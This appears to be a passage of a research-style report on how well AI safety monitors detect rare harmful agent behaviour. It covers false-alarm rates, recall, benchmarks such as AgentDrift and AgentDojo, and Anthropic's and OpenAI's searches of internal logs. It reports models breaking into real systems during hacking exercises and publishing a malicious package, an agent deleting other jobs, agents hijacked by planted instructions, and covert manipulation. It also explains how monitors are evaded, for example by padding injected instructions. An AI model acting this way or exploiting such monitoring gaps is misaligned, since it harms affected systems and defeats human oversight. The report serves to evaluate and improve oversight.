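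On a balanced test, at least 74% of each monitor's alarms would be true. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the logistic regression would raise about 250 false alarms for every true one. Even across the attack shares in the audited evaluations, the same monitor's precision would range from about 43% to 96%.

A fifth monitor, which looked for characteristic words and word pairs in the full text, had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on the 825 harmless test transcripts. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.36%. At that rate, its precision would be about 17% if 0.1% of transcripts were attacks. A later test on a different benchmark showed that the monitor's near-perfect score had more to do with the way Llama wrote the transcripts than with hijacking.

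### Harmless transcripts that look like attacks

Hard negatives are harmless transcripts that closely resemble harmful ones. Like glitches in a gravitational-wave search, they cause a disproportionate share of the false alarms in a transcript search, even though they may be a minority of the harmless material.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's AgentDrift benchmark includes 1,500 harmless cases that resemble attacks. In one, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. An email in the thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. Both phrases are typical of attacks, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the agent does only what the user asked. In one of the benchmark's real attacks, a bank's fee-lookup tool returns a fake policy with an instruction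 to send sensitive information to an audit address at "usbank-external.com". The agent then adds that address as a payee. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs information about who owns the address and what the user wanted.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless transcripts and 39% of hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test transcripts but caused about 55% of the false alarms. The precision at a 2% attack rate depended heavily on the mix:

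| Harmless transcripts in the test | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | 12% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 39% | 3.9% |

The monitor, its threshold and the prevalence are the same in all three rows. AUROC has the same problem because it also depends on which harmless transcripts are in the comparison.

A time-shifted background is made of real detector noise, so it contains glitches at their natural rate. The 27% in AgentDrift, by contrast, is the proportion that Pinjari and Saint-Germain chose to generate. Transcripts from office email might include fewer suspicious-looking ones, and transcripts from security exercises many more.

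A monitor that can interpret text does better on some of this material. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors on coding agents, some of which go rogue, for example by stealing data. A monitor that matched fixed patterns had a recall of 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless runs. A language model had a recall of 95% and flagged 5.6%. At the test set's prevalence of 8.1%, precision was 9% for the pattern matcher and 60% for the language model. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the language model's precision would be about 1.7%. Language models can also misclassify hard negatives, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain found when they used one to check AgentDrift's labels.

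Raising the threshold helps only if false alarms tend to score lower than true ones. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of benchmark and monitor. In each combination, between 39% and 58% of the alarms came from safe transcripts. When the team sorted the alarms by the monitor's score, true and false ones were mixed throughout the list, so no threshold separated them.

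Yan and colleagues trained a second model to move the likely false alarms to the front of the review queue. They needed safe transcripts as training examples, but the monitor had already passed most of the transcripts that people had confirmed to be safe. These may look quite different from false alarms, which are safe transcripts that the monitor flagged, so the team had to adjust the safe examples to resemble the flagged ones. A developer who builds a calibration set from transcripts that never raised an alarm would face the same bias. The set would contain too few hard negatives, and the developer would underestimate the false-positive rate.

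Some attacks are also harder to detect than others, so recall depends on which ones a test contains. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tried their own simple logistic regression on surface features. It caught 88% of the hijacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 23% of those in which the agent inserted one harmful step later on, and 8% of those in which it deviated for a step or two and then recovered.

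A developer also has to decide how to count failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instructions and refuses to follow them. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 22% of these. Those flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect hijacked agents, but correct detections if it is meant to detect any attempted attack.

### New tools and a new benchmark

As agents acquire new tools, a monitor may have to judge calls to tools that were not in its training data. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of the tools at test time. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.787. A simpler version of the logistic regression, which had never used tool names, stayed at 0.830, the lowest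 AUROC of the three when no names were hidden but the highest when all of them were.

The neural network failed because it used a single input for all unknown tools, and that input never appeared in training, so the value attached to it was meaningless. When the team replaced a random fifth of the tool names with this input during training, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% to 7% however many names they hid. The AUROC still fell, but only to 0.794.

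Thresholds also failed for a monitor that had no such gap in its training. This monitor converted the text of each step into numbers that reflect its meaning. Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four of the five kinds of work and tested it on the fifth. When the fifth was coding, web browsing or medical records, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. With the other two, the problem was recall, which fell to 35% for banking and 62% for email. The AUROC was above 0.9 in every case, so the ranking remained good even though the threshold was wrong.

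The next test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real language models work on tasks in email, travel, banking and Slack while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. The team had 2,294 transcripts of hijacked runs and 392 of harmless ones. All the monitors trained on AgentDrift ranked these transcripts no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. When the team trained the same types of monitor on AgentDojo itself, they reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996, so the task was learnable.

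The monitors that read the text had learned the quirks of each benchmark. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless transcripts and 5% of the attacks because of how the generator wrote them. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked transcripts and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that checked only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. Some monitors also relied on the length of the tools' output, which an attacker can change. When the team added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction in AgentDrift, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the neural network's fell to zero. The team changed only the stored transcripts and did not test whether the padded attacks would still work on an agent.

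AlignmentCheck, which the team had not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.93 with either language model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs, which gives a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. On AgentDrift, the same combination flagged 31% of the harmless transcripts and had a precision of 5.4%. A developer who knew the precision on only one benchmark could therefore misjudge it on the other by a factor of six. The AgentDojo result may also overstate how well the monitor works, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

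### What counts as one alarm

An agent monitor's false-positive rate can be measured per step, per run or per task. Gao gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the false alarms are independent, it wrongly flags 40% of harmless ten-step runs. Without independence, that rate can range from 5%, if every step is flagged in the affected runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one false alarm.

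More test steps won't narrow that range. A developer has to decide what a reviewer will handle as one case, then set the threshold on cases of that kind.

Gao tested this with AgentDojo and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The monitor read the model's activations just after the model received planted instructions and before it acted on them, then predicted whether the model would carry them out. The model attempted each task ten times, and Gao counted the ten attempts as one case, as a developer might if the system retried its tasks. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 included at least one safe attempt and 38 included at least one unsafe attempt.

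To set the thresholds, Gao took the highest score among the safe attempts in each of 100 other cases and ranked these 100 scores. The second highest became the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the fifth highest became the threshold for 10%. These ranks leave a margin, so the true rate should stay within the limit with 95% confidence.

One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao compared individual attempts. But it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% setting, and only four at the 10% setting. AUROC measures only how often an unsafe attempt outscores a safe one, which it usually did here. To trigger an alarm, an unsafe attempt had to outscore the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly all of 100 groups of ten.

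The number of attempts per case had a large effect. Gao recalculated the results for a monitor that reads the visible text instead of the activations. At the 5% setting, it detected 36% of the unsafe cases with one attempt per case, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. These figures are rough because the set of unsafe cases also changed with the number of attempts, and the one-attempt version had only 14.

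The thresholds for 10% false alarms failed in the opposite direction. Gao's main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%), and the text monitor in 15 (20.0%). The calibration had put the rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets involved different user tasks, which apparently explains the excess. False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the Slack tasks, where its false-positive rate was 14%, against 3% overall.

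This small experiment used one model and one type of attack. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and formally classifies the 38 as too few.

### Too few examples to set a threshold

In another of Gao's tests, on an agent working in customer-management software, the calibration set was too small to support any threshold. The strictest threshold a calibration set can provide is its highest harmless score. By the exact form of the rule of three, certifying that threshold with 95% confidence takes 59 independent harmless examples for a 5% false-alarm rate and 29 for 10%. The calibration set had only 23 independent task templates with a safe run, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, and a table of results would have listed its false-positive rate as zero.

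The test set contained 2,237 steps, but they came from only 28 independent templates with a safe run, so counting the steps would not have revealed the shortage.

Calibration does work when its assumptions hold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) also counted an alarm at any step as one alarm for the whole output. Their monitor scores the safety of an answer as a language model produces it and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They based the threshold on the share of safe calibration outputs that would have triggered an alarm at any point, so they didn't need to assume that the steps were independent.

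Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on solutions to mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and a set of harmful and harmless responses. The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit in all three. In each test, the calibration and test data came from the same distribution, which was not true of Gao's 10% thresholds. The strictest limit tried was 5%, which would allow five million false alarms in a store of 100 million transcripts.

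### Hidden manipulation at lower prevalence

The same problem affects monitors that judge what a model tells its users. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr studied ten kinds of hidden manipulation, such as covert advertising, false claims of expertise and refusal of legitimate questions. They instructed two small language models to manipulate users only on certain topics. One model, for example, refused questions about pizza but answered others normally. They used 400 prompts for each kind, and about half led to a manipulative answer. They then asked larger language models to judge the answers.

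The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 when the prompt described the kind of manipulation to look for. The precisions again come from the formula.

| Kind of manipulation | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 99% | 24% | 80% | 18% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Disinformation | 88% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
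| Political manipulation | 98% | 1% | 99% | 83% | 49% | 8.7% |
| False claims of consensus | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows are based on very little evidence. The judge wrongly flagged 2 of 195 harmless answers for political manipulation and none of 200 for false consensus. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate for false consensus could still be as high as 1.5%, and precision at a prevalence of 0.1% could then be as low as 6%. With 200 harmless answers, one false alarm changes the measured rate by half a percentage point, which is more than any tolerable rate for a large store of logs.

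A developer often won't know which kind of manipulation to look for. When Srivastav and colleagues asked only whether an answer was manipulative, GPT-4.1's average false-positive rate rose from 10% to 19%, and the share of manipulative answers it missed from 12% to 20%. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of the harmless answers but missed 52% of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of the manipulative answers and flagged 66% of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless answers than GPT-4.1 did, at 10%, but missed more manipulative ones, at 27%.

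The team also gave GPT-4.1 all ten descriptions at once. It missed only 9% of the manipulative answers, but its false-positive rate rose to 29%, nearly three times the rate with a single description. This is a look-elsewhere effect within one prompt, because a harmless answer has ten ways to seem suspicious. Ten independent judges, each with a 10% false-positive rate, would together flag 65% of harmless answers, so the ten judgements overlap a good deal. Some of the extra alarms may have been correct, since each answer's label covered only one kind of manipulation.

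The team's simpler classifiers, which compared the wording of answers, also had trouble with hard negatives, often flagging normal answers on topics similar to those used to trigger manipulation. An honest answer about what right-wing extremists believe contains much of the same language as propaganda.

### What a labelled benchmark cannot measure

A benchmark's designers choose its prevalence, so researchers have to take a realistic figure from elsewhere or assume one. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8% because about that share of user queries in real deployments are malicious. The paper acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave and calls it the closest available proxy. To be considered informative, a monitor had to miss at most 25% of unethical runs and have a precision of at least 70%. No monitor met both conditions. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the runs,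 and Gemma3-27B missed only 14% but had a precision of 35%. If the real prevalence were 0.08% instead of 8%, Gemma's precision would be about 0.5%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test prevalences below 1% in their main comparisons because their test set was too small.

Benchmarks also contain only the hard negatives that someone thought to create. In AgentDrift, Llama wrote them from fixed instructions, one of which required every recipient to belong to the user's own organisation, but a real employee may have a good reason to send a file to an outside accountant. Developers need large reference pools of real harmless conversations to find out what else in ordinary use looks suspicious.

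Errors in the labels also limit how low a false-positive rate a benchmark can establish. In the manipulation study, three people checked a tenth of the labels, and their majority verdict disagreed with 5 of the 40 they checked for needless refusal. Some of the judge's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct. A benchmark could establish a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its harmless labels were wrong.

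A benchmark measures recall only for the kinds of harmful behaviour it contains, much as astronomers' injections measure recall only for the signals they simulate. If a model misbehaves in a way that nobody has labelled, its transcripts may be among the benchmark's harmless examples. An alarm on one of them would count as a false alarm, and a developer who adjusted the monitor to prevent it would make the behaviour harder to find.

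## Searches of real AI logs for harmful events

A developer's own logs contain real transcripts, with harmful events at their natural rate, whereas a benchmark uses an artificial mixture. But the logs lack a benchmark's labels, so nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain harmful events. The developer can count the alarms and read the transcripts that raised them, but it can't count the harmful events that raised no alarm.

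Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be the only companies that have published anything about how they monitor the agents they use internally, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The table lists five searches by the two companies.

| Search | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search for unauthorised access | About 141,000 transcripts | Three incidents |
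| Anthropic, second search for unauthorised access | About 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million passed the first stage; four incidents, all already known |
| Anthropic, contractor platforms | About 133 million exchanges | 1,197 transcripts flagged; no clear misuse |
| Anthropic, routine monitoring of internal use | Between 0.02% and 100% of traffic, depending on its type | About 50 agent runs a week for people to read |
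| OpenAI, internal coding agents | Tens of millions of runs in five months | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level |

### Anthropic's searches for unauthorised access

In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. In these exercises, a model reads a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret text from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly left the connection open in some of the exercises it built. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents.

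The search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out how long it took to find the fourth incident, even for a developer that can search on a scale almost no other could match.

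The first search found three of the four incidents Anthropic now knows about. Recall figures are rare for searches of real logs, and Anthropic got this one by accident. A better monitor or a lower threshold would not have found the fourth incident, because it was in transcripts that the search did not cover.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents started by another agent), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that had such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or greater severity,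 so milder cases may exist among the 9.2 million.

### How selective the second stage had to be

The first stage passed on 1.9% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million, which was still far too many for people to read. Reading them at ten minutes each would occupy about 770 people for a year, and ten minutes is optimistic because the runs in the known incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

One of the four incidents consisted of four runs against the same target, so there were seven harmful runs altogether. The table shows how low the second stage's false-positive rate would have to be to leave people with a given number of false alarms, assuming that these seven were the only harmful runs in the store and that both stages kept all of them.

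| False alarms for people to read | False-positive rate of the second stage | False-positive rate of the whole search | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 4,800 | 0.007% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 48,000 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 480,000 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 4.8 million | 6.5% |
| 7 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 69 million | 50% |

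Anthropic's routine monitoring sends people about 50 agent runs a week to review, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At that pace, 1,000 alarms would take 20 weeks to review and 10,000 would take nearly four years. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and published the result of the wider search on September 9, so it had less than six weeks. Reviewers could have read about 300 transcripts in that time, and keeping false alarms to that number would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 31,000. Anthropic may have assigned more people to the job or added another automated stage.

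The language-model monitors in the previous section's benchmarks were much less selective. In one of the better results, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs in AgentDojo. At that rate, the second stage would have produced 350,000 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic was asking a narrower question. A benchmark monitor has to decide whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, while Claude had to decide whether a model had got into a real outside system, which is quite easy to rule out for most transcripts that contain a web address.

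The first stage saves a great deal of computing, but it may save people very little reading. Suppose that Claude would wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the harmless transcripts in the whole store, or about 48,000. Transcripts that resemble a break-in seem likely to mention a web address, and if all 48,000 do, they all pass the first stage. The second stage then has a false-positive rate of one in 190 on the transcripts it reads, even though the monitor is the same. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary transcripts will be much too low for a later stage, because the first filter removes the easy transcripts and leaves the harmless ones that are hardest to tell from real break-ins.

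Anthropic's summary of the search does not include the number of transcripts Claude flagged out of the 9.2 million. That number would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. True events are so rare that practically every alarm is false, so the developer can divide the number of alarms by the number of transcripts. If Claude had flagged 1,000 transcripts and seven were true events, counting those seven as false alarms would change the rate by less than 1%. This makes the false-alarm rate the easiest of these measures to obtain from a search of real logs.

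### Wide searches and narrow ones

The harmful runs were heavily concentrated in one small part of the stored transcripts. The first search found six among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500, while the seven known runs amount to one in 69 million across the 481 million transcripts. The rate can be even higher within a single exercise. In late July the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with real internet access, and according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of the runs.

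That concentration made the narrow search much easier. A monitor with a false-positive rate of one in 9,200 would raise about 15 false alarms on the narrow search's 141,000 transcripts, alongside the six true ones, so 28% of its alarms would be true. On the wider search's 9.2 million transcripts, which include all seven harmful runs, only 0.7% of its alarms would be true. A developer who knows where harmful events are likely can therefore use a much less selective monitor.

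But the first search was narrow, and it missed an incident because an AI agent had to decide what to include. A wide search avoids that decision but produces many more false alarms. A reasonable compromise would be to search the suspicious part of the logs with a loose threshold and the rest with a strict one, as GstLAL does when it gives more weight to ordinary mergers than to very heavy ones. The developer would still have some chance of finding an incident in an unexpected place.

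An independent record of what happened could also help with the choice. A computer network can log its outgoing connections whether or not they appear in a transcript, and this log would show which runs had reached the internet. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the exercises and who was responsible for reviewing them. It also repeated a question, so far unanswered, about whether anyone had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before July 23.

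### Re-finding known incidents

Anthropic's second search passed one test by finding all four known incidents again. Missing one would have clearly shown that something was wrong, but finding all four is much weaker evidence that the search has high recall. Four is a small number, and the four may not be a random sample of all the incidents in the store. Even if they were, a search with a recall of just 47% would find all four one time in twenty.

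Anthropic had already found these incidents, so they were not a random sample and are probably easier to find than the average incident. Suppose that a store of logs contains 20 incidents. Four are blatant, and any search will find them. The other 16 are subtle, and a search has a 5% chance of finding each one. A search then has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of finding only the four blatant incidents. If a second search also finds only those four, it will have re-found every known incident and discovered no new ones, but its recall will be only 20%.

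The four incidents also resembled one another, since all of them occurred in hacking exercises from the same outside company, with the same kind of misconfiguration. Finding them again is some evidence of recall for break-ins during hacking exercises, but very little evidence of recall in the training environments and subagent logs that made the second search so much larger. Because Anthropic designed the wider search after finding all four incidents, it almost certainly had them in mind when it chose what to look for. Astronomers face the same problem if they tune a search on the signals they later use to test it.

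Anthropic used the incidents to test several of its monitors. New monitors that can block an action while a model is working caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the classifiers in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. New offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, but they caught the others.

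These tests can reveal a serious weakness, as the last one did, but three are too few to measure recall precisely. Two successes in three attempts are compatible with any recall between 9% and 99%, at 95% confidence. The miss also matters for the big search, because Claude read the logs there too, and a monitor may share the errors of the model it judges.

### Chats with outside contractors

Anthropic has also searched the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Because there were no recorded alarms, Anthropic had to search the transcripts.

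It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent and flag harmful biological content. The table shows what happened to the flagged messages next.

| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) | 378 |
| Left over | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

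This search produced fewer alarms than the search for break-ins, few enough for people to handle. The classifier flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. A transcript may contain many exchanges, so this is not a false-positive rate per transcript. If transcripts averaged ten exchanges, there were 13.3 million transcripts, and the classifier flagged about one in 11,000.

Anthropic then removed 95% of the alarms according to who had written the messages. Astronomers do something similar when they discard data from times when an instrument was faulty. This leaves less material to read, but it assumes that the discarded material contains no true events. The 30 random transcripts partly checked this assumption. If none of the 30 was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be, at 95% confidence. The Next Web's account mentions no such check on the 757 transcripts from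 Anthropic's own teams.

Whether the other alarms were false depends on what the classifier was supposed to find. It was prompted to find harmful biological content, which red-teamers produce when they try to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. By that standard, most of the 378 alarms were probably correct. But Anthropic was looking for people who intended harm, and none of the 62 transcripts clearly showed such intent.

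The red-teaming conversations could have provided an estimate of recall, because they work much like injections. Red-teamers had put harmful requests into the data, and Anthropic knew which conversations were theirs. But The Next Web doesn't report how many of those conversations contained harmful biological requests. The recall of a classifier that flagged 378 would be about 95% if the total was 400 and about 9% if it was 4,000.

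It is also not entirely clear how much of the material the search covered. The Next Web writes that Claude read every human message from the period, whereas *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a search of the transcripts that Anthropic had retained. Neither the classifier nor the staff could have examined any transcripts that Anthropic had deleted.

### Sampling in routine monitoring

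The searches so far were one-off investigations. Anthropic also runs monitors over its own staff's use of its models all year round, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in an appendix. Reading everything with a large model would be expensive, so the monitors read only a sample of most kinds of traffic. These are the rates that the commentary lists:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
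|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that also reads the model's input covers about half of the text from common agent software at some point. A second stage then filters out likely false alarms, leaving about 50 runs a week for researchers to read.

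Sampling puts a ceiling on recall. If s is the share of events that fall in the sample, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the shares that the monitor, the filter and the human reviewer each keep out of what reaches them, then

recall = s × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Suppose the monitor keeps 90% of the events, the filter 80% and the reviewer 90%. Recall would then be 65% without sampling, 16% with 25% sampling and about 0.13% with 0.2% sampling. A perfect monitor would raise that last figure to only 0.14%.

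According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from its models all occurred in traffic that the company samples at 0.2%. The chance of catching such an incident depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or single steps. If it samples whole runs, each run has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If it samples single steps, a run with 1,000 steps has an 86% chance of having at least one step sampled. But most of those steps may look harmless on their own. If only 20 reveal that something is wrong, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 4%.

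A small sample can still be useful for measuring something common. If 1% of runs showed a bad habit, a 0.2% sample of a million runs would contain about 20 examples. If an event occurred only a few times in those million runs, the same sample would usually contain none. Developers can therefore use sampling to learn how their models tend to behave, but it is a very poor way to look for a break-in.

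Some activity leaves no transcript, so any search through logs has zero recall for harmful events in it. The commentary retells an incident in which an employee's agent, whose work Anthropic was not logging, deleted many other computing jobs. The company learned about it from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a related objection to the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it went back through its logs after a similar incident at OpenAI. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring as a way to catch single incidents, but Anthropic's argument concerned behaviour that would recur across many runs, which a sample has many more chances to catch.

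### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its employees use. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, its system screened tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues hidden aims of its own.

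If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 90 million, between one in 10,000 and one in 90,000 runs produced moderate alerts. These alerts averaged about 46 a week over five months, close to the roughly 50 a week that Anthropic's staff receive. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but the similarity suggests that these totals may depend as much on how many alerts people can read as on how often the models misbehave. A developer usually adjusts its threshold or adds filters until the number of alerts is manageable.

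Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI employees who were deliberately testing the system. IT Brief UK does not report how many, so readers can't work out how many of the rest were false alarms. Here, too, the tests could serve as injections if OpenAI published how many it had run and how many had raised an alert. No alerts reached the highest level, but this sets an upper limit on how common scheming is only if the monitor would have recognised it.

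OpenAI offers some evidence on recall. Its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as suspicious, as well as others that nobody had reported. GovAI replies that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's four incidents. An employee may notice and report a deleted file or a strange message, and a monitor will probably flag it too, but both could miss a subtle error that an agent slipped into a long piece of code.

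The monitoring's coverage was also incomplete. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the monitoring from inside OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 and found gaps in the system used up to July 21. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told METR it has fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

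### Testing the whole search

A better test of recall uses synthetic attacks, transcripts that researchers write or generate to contain the kind of harm the monitor should detect. According to GovAI, both companies use them. Astronomers use injections in much the same way.

Astronomers count the injections that survive the whole search. Anthropic's published figures show how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack also passes the later filters and reaches a person. That second rate could be much lower, because the filters have to reduce everything the monitors flag to about 50 runs a week. If a monitor flagged 95% of the synthetic attacks and a filter then discarded half of those, people would see only 47.5% of the attacks, but the published figure would be 95%.

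GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output that they monitor in each kind of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, and the share of those that the person escalates. The product of these three shares would be the recall of the whole search for attacks of that kind. GovAI also recommends that companies publish the delay between an attack and its detection, which was about seven months for the fourth of Anthropic's incidents.

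The result would depend on the quality of the synthetic attacks. A language model asked for a thousand examples of sabotage may produce only variations on the few kinds its prompt describes, and a monitor built on a similar model may recognise them unusually easily. GovAI therefore adds that synthetic attacks should resemble those a real misaligned model might attempt, which is difficult when there are hardly any real ones for comparison. Gravitational-wave astronomers have a great advantage here because they can calculate what signal a merger should produce.

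In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's monitoring in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the company's safeguards. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

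They based this judgement only on the internal version of the Risk Report and call their review relatively lightweight, so it is an informed reading of Anthropic's evidence, not a new measurement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. On September 9, before the review came out, Anthropic announced a separate agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and gave METR access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

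## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

To estimate how often its models misbehave from a monitor's alarms, a developer has to correct for the harmless transcripts the monitor flags and the harmful ones it misses. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and AI researchers have borrowed their correction.

### Correcting the alarm rate

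Let A be the share of transcripts that raise an alarm, r the monitor's recall, f its false-positive rate and π the prevalence. A is then the denominator of the precision formula from the first section:

A = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which takes its name from the two researchers who published it in 1978:

π = (A − f) / (r − f)

If 5% of transcripts raise an alarm, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%, then prevalence is 4/79, or about 5.1%. This is close to the alarm rate because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out.

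The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately r and f are estimated. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the same rapid test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%.

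The variance formula shows where this uncertainty comes from. If the search covers N transcripts, and the developer measured r on m harmful examples and f on h harmless ones, then

variance ≈ [A(1 − A)/N + π² r(1 − r)/m + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/h] / (r − f)²

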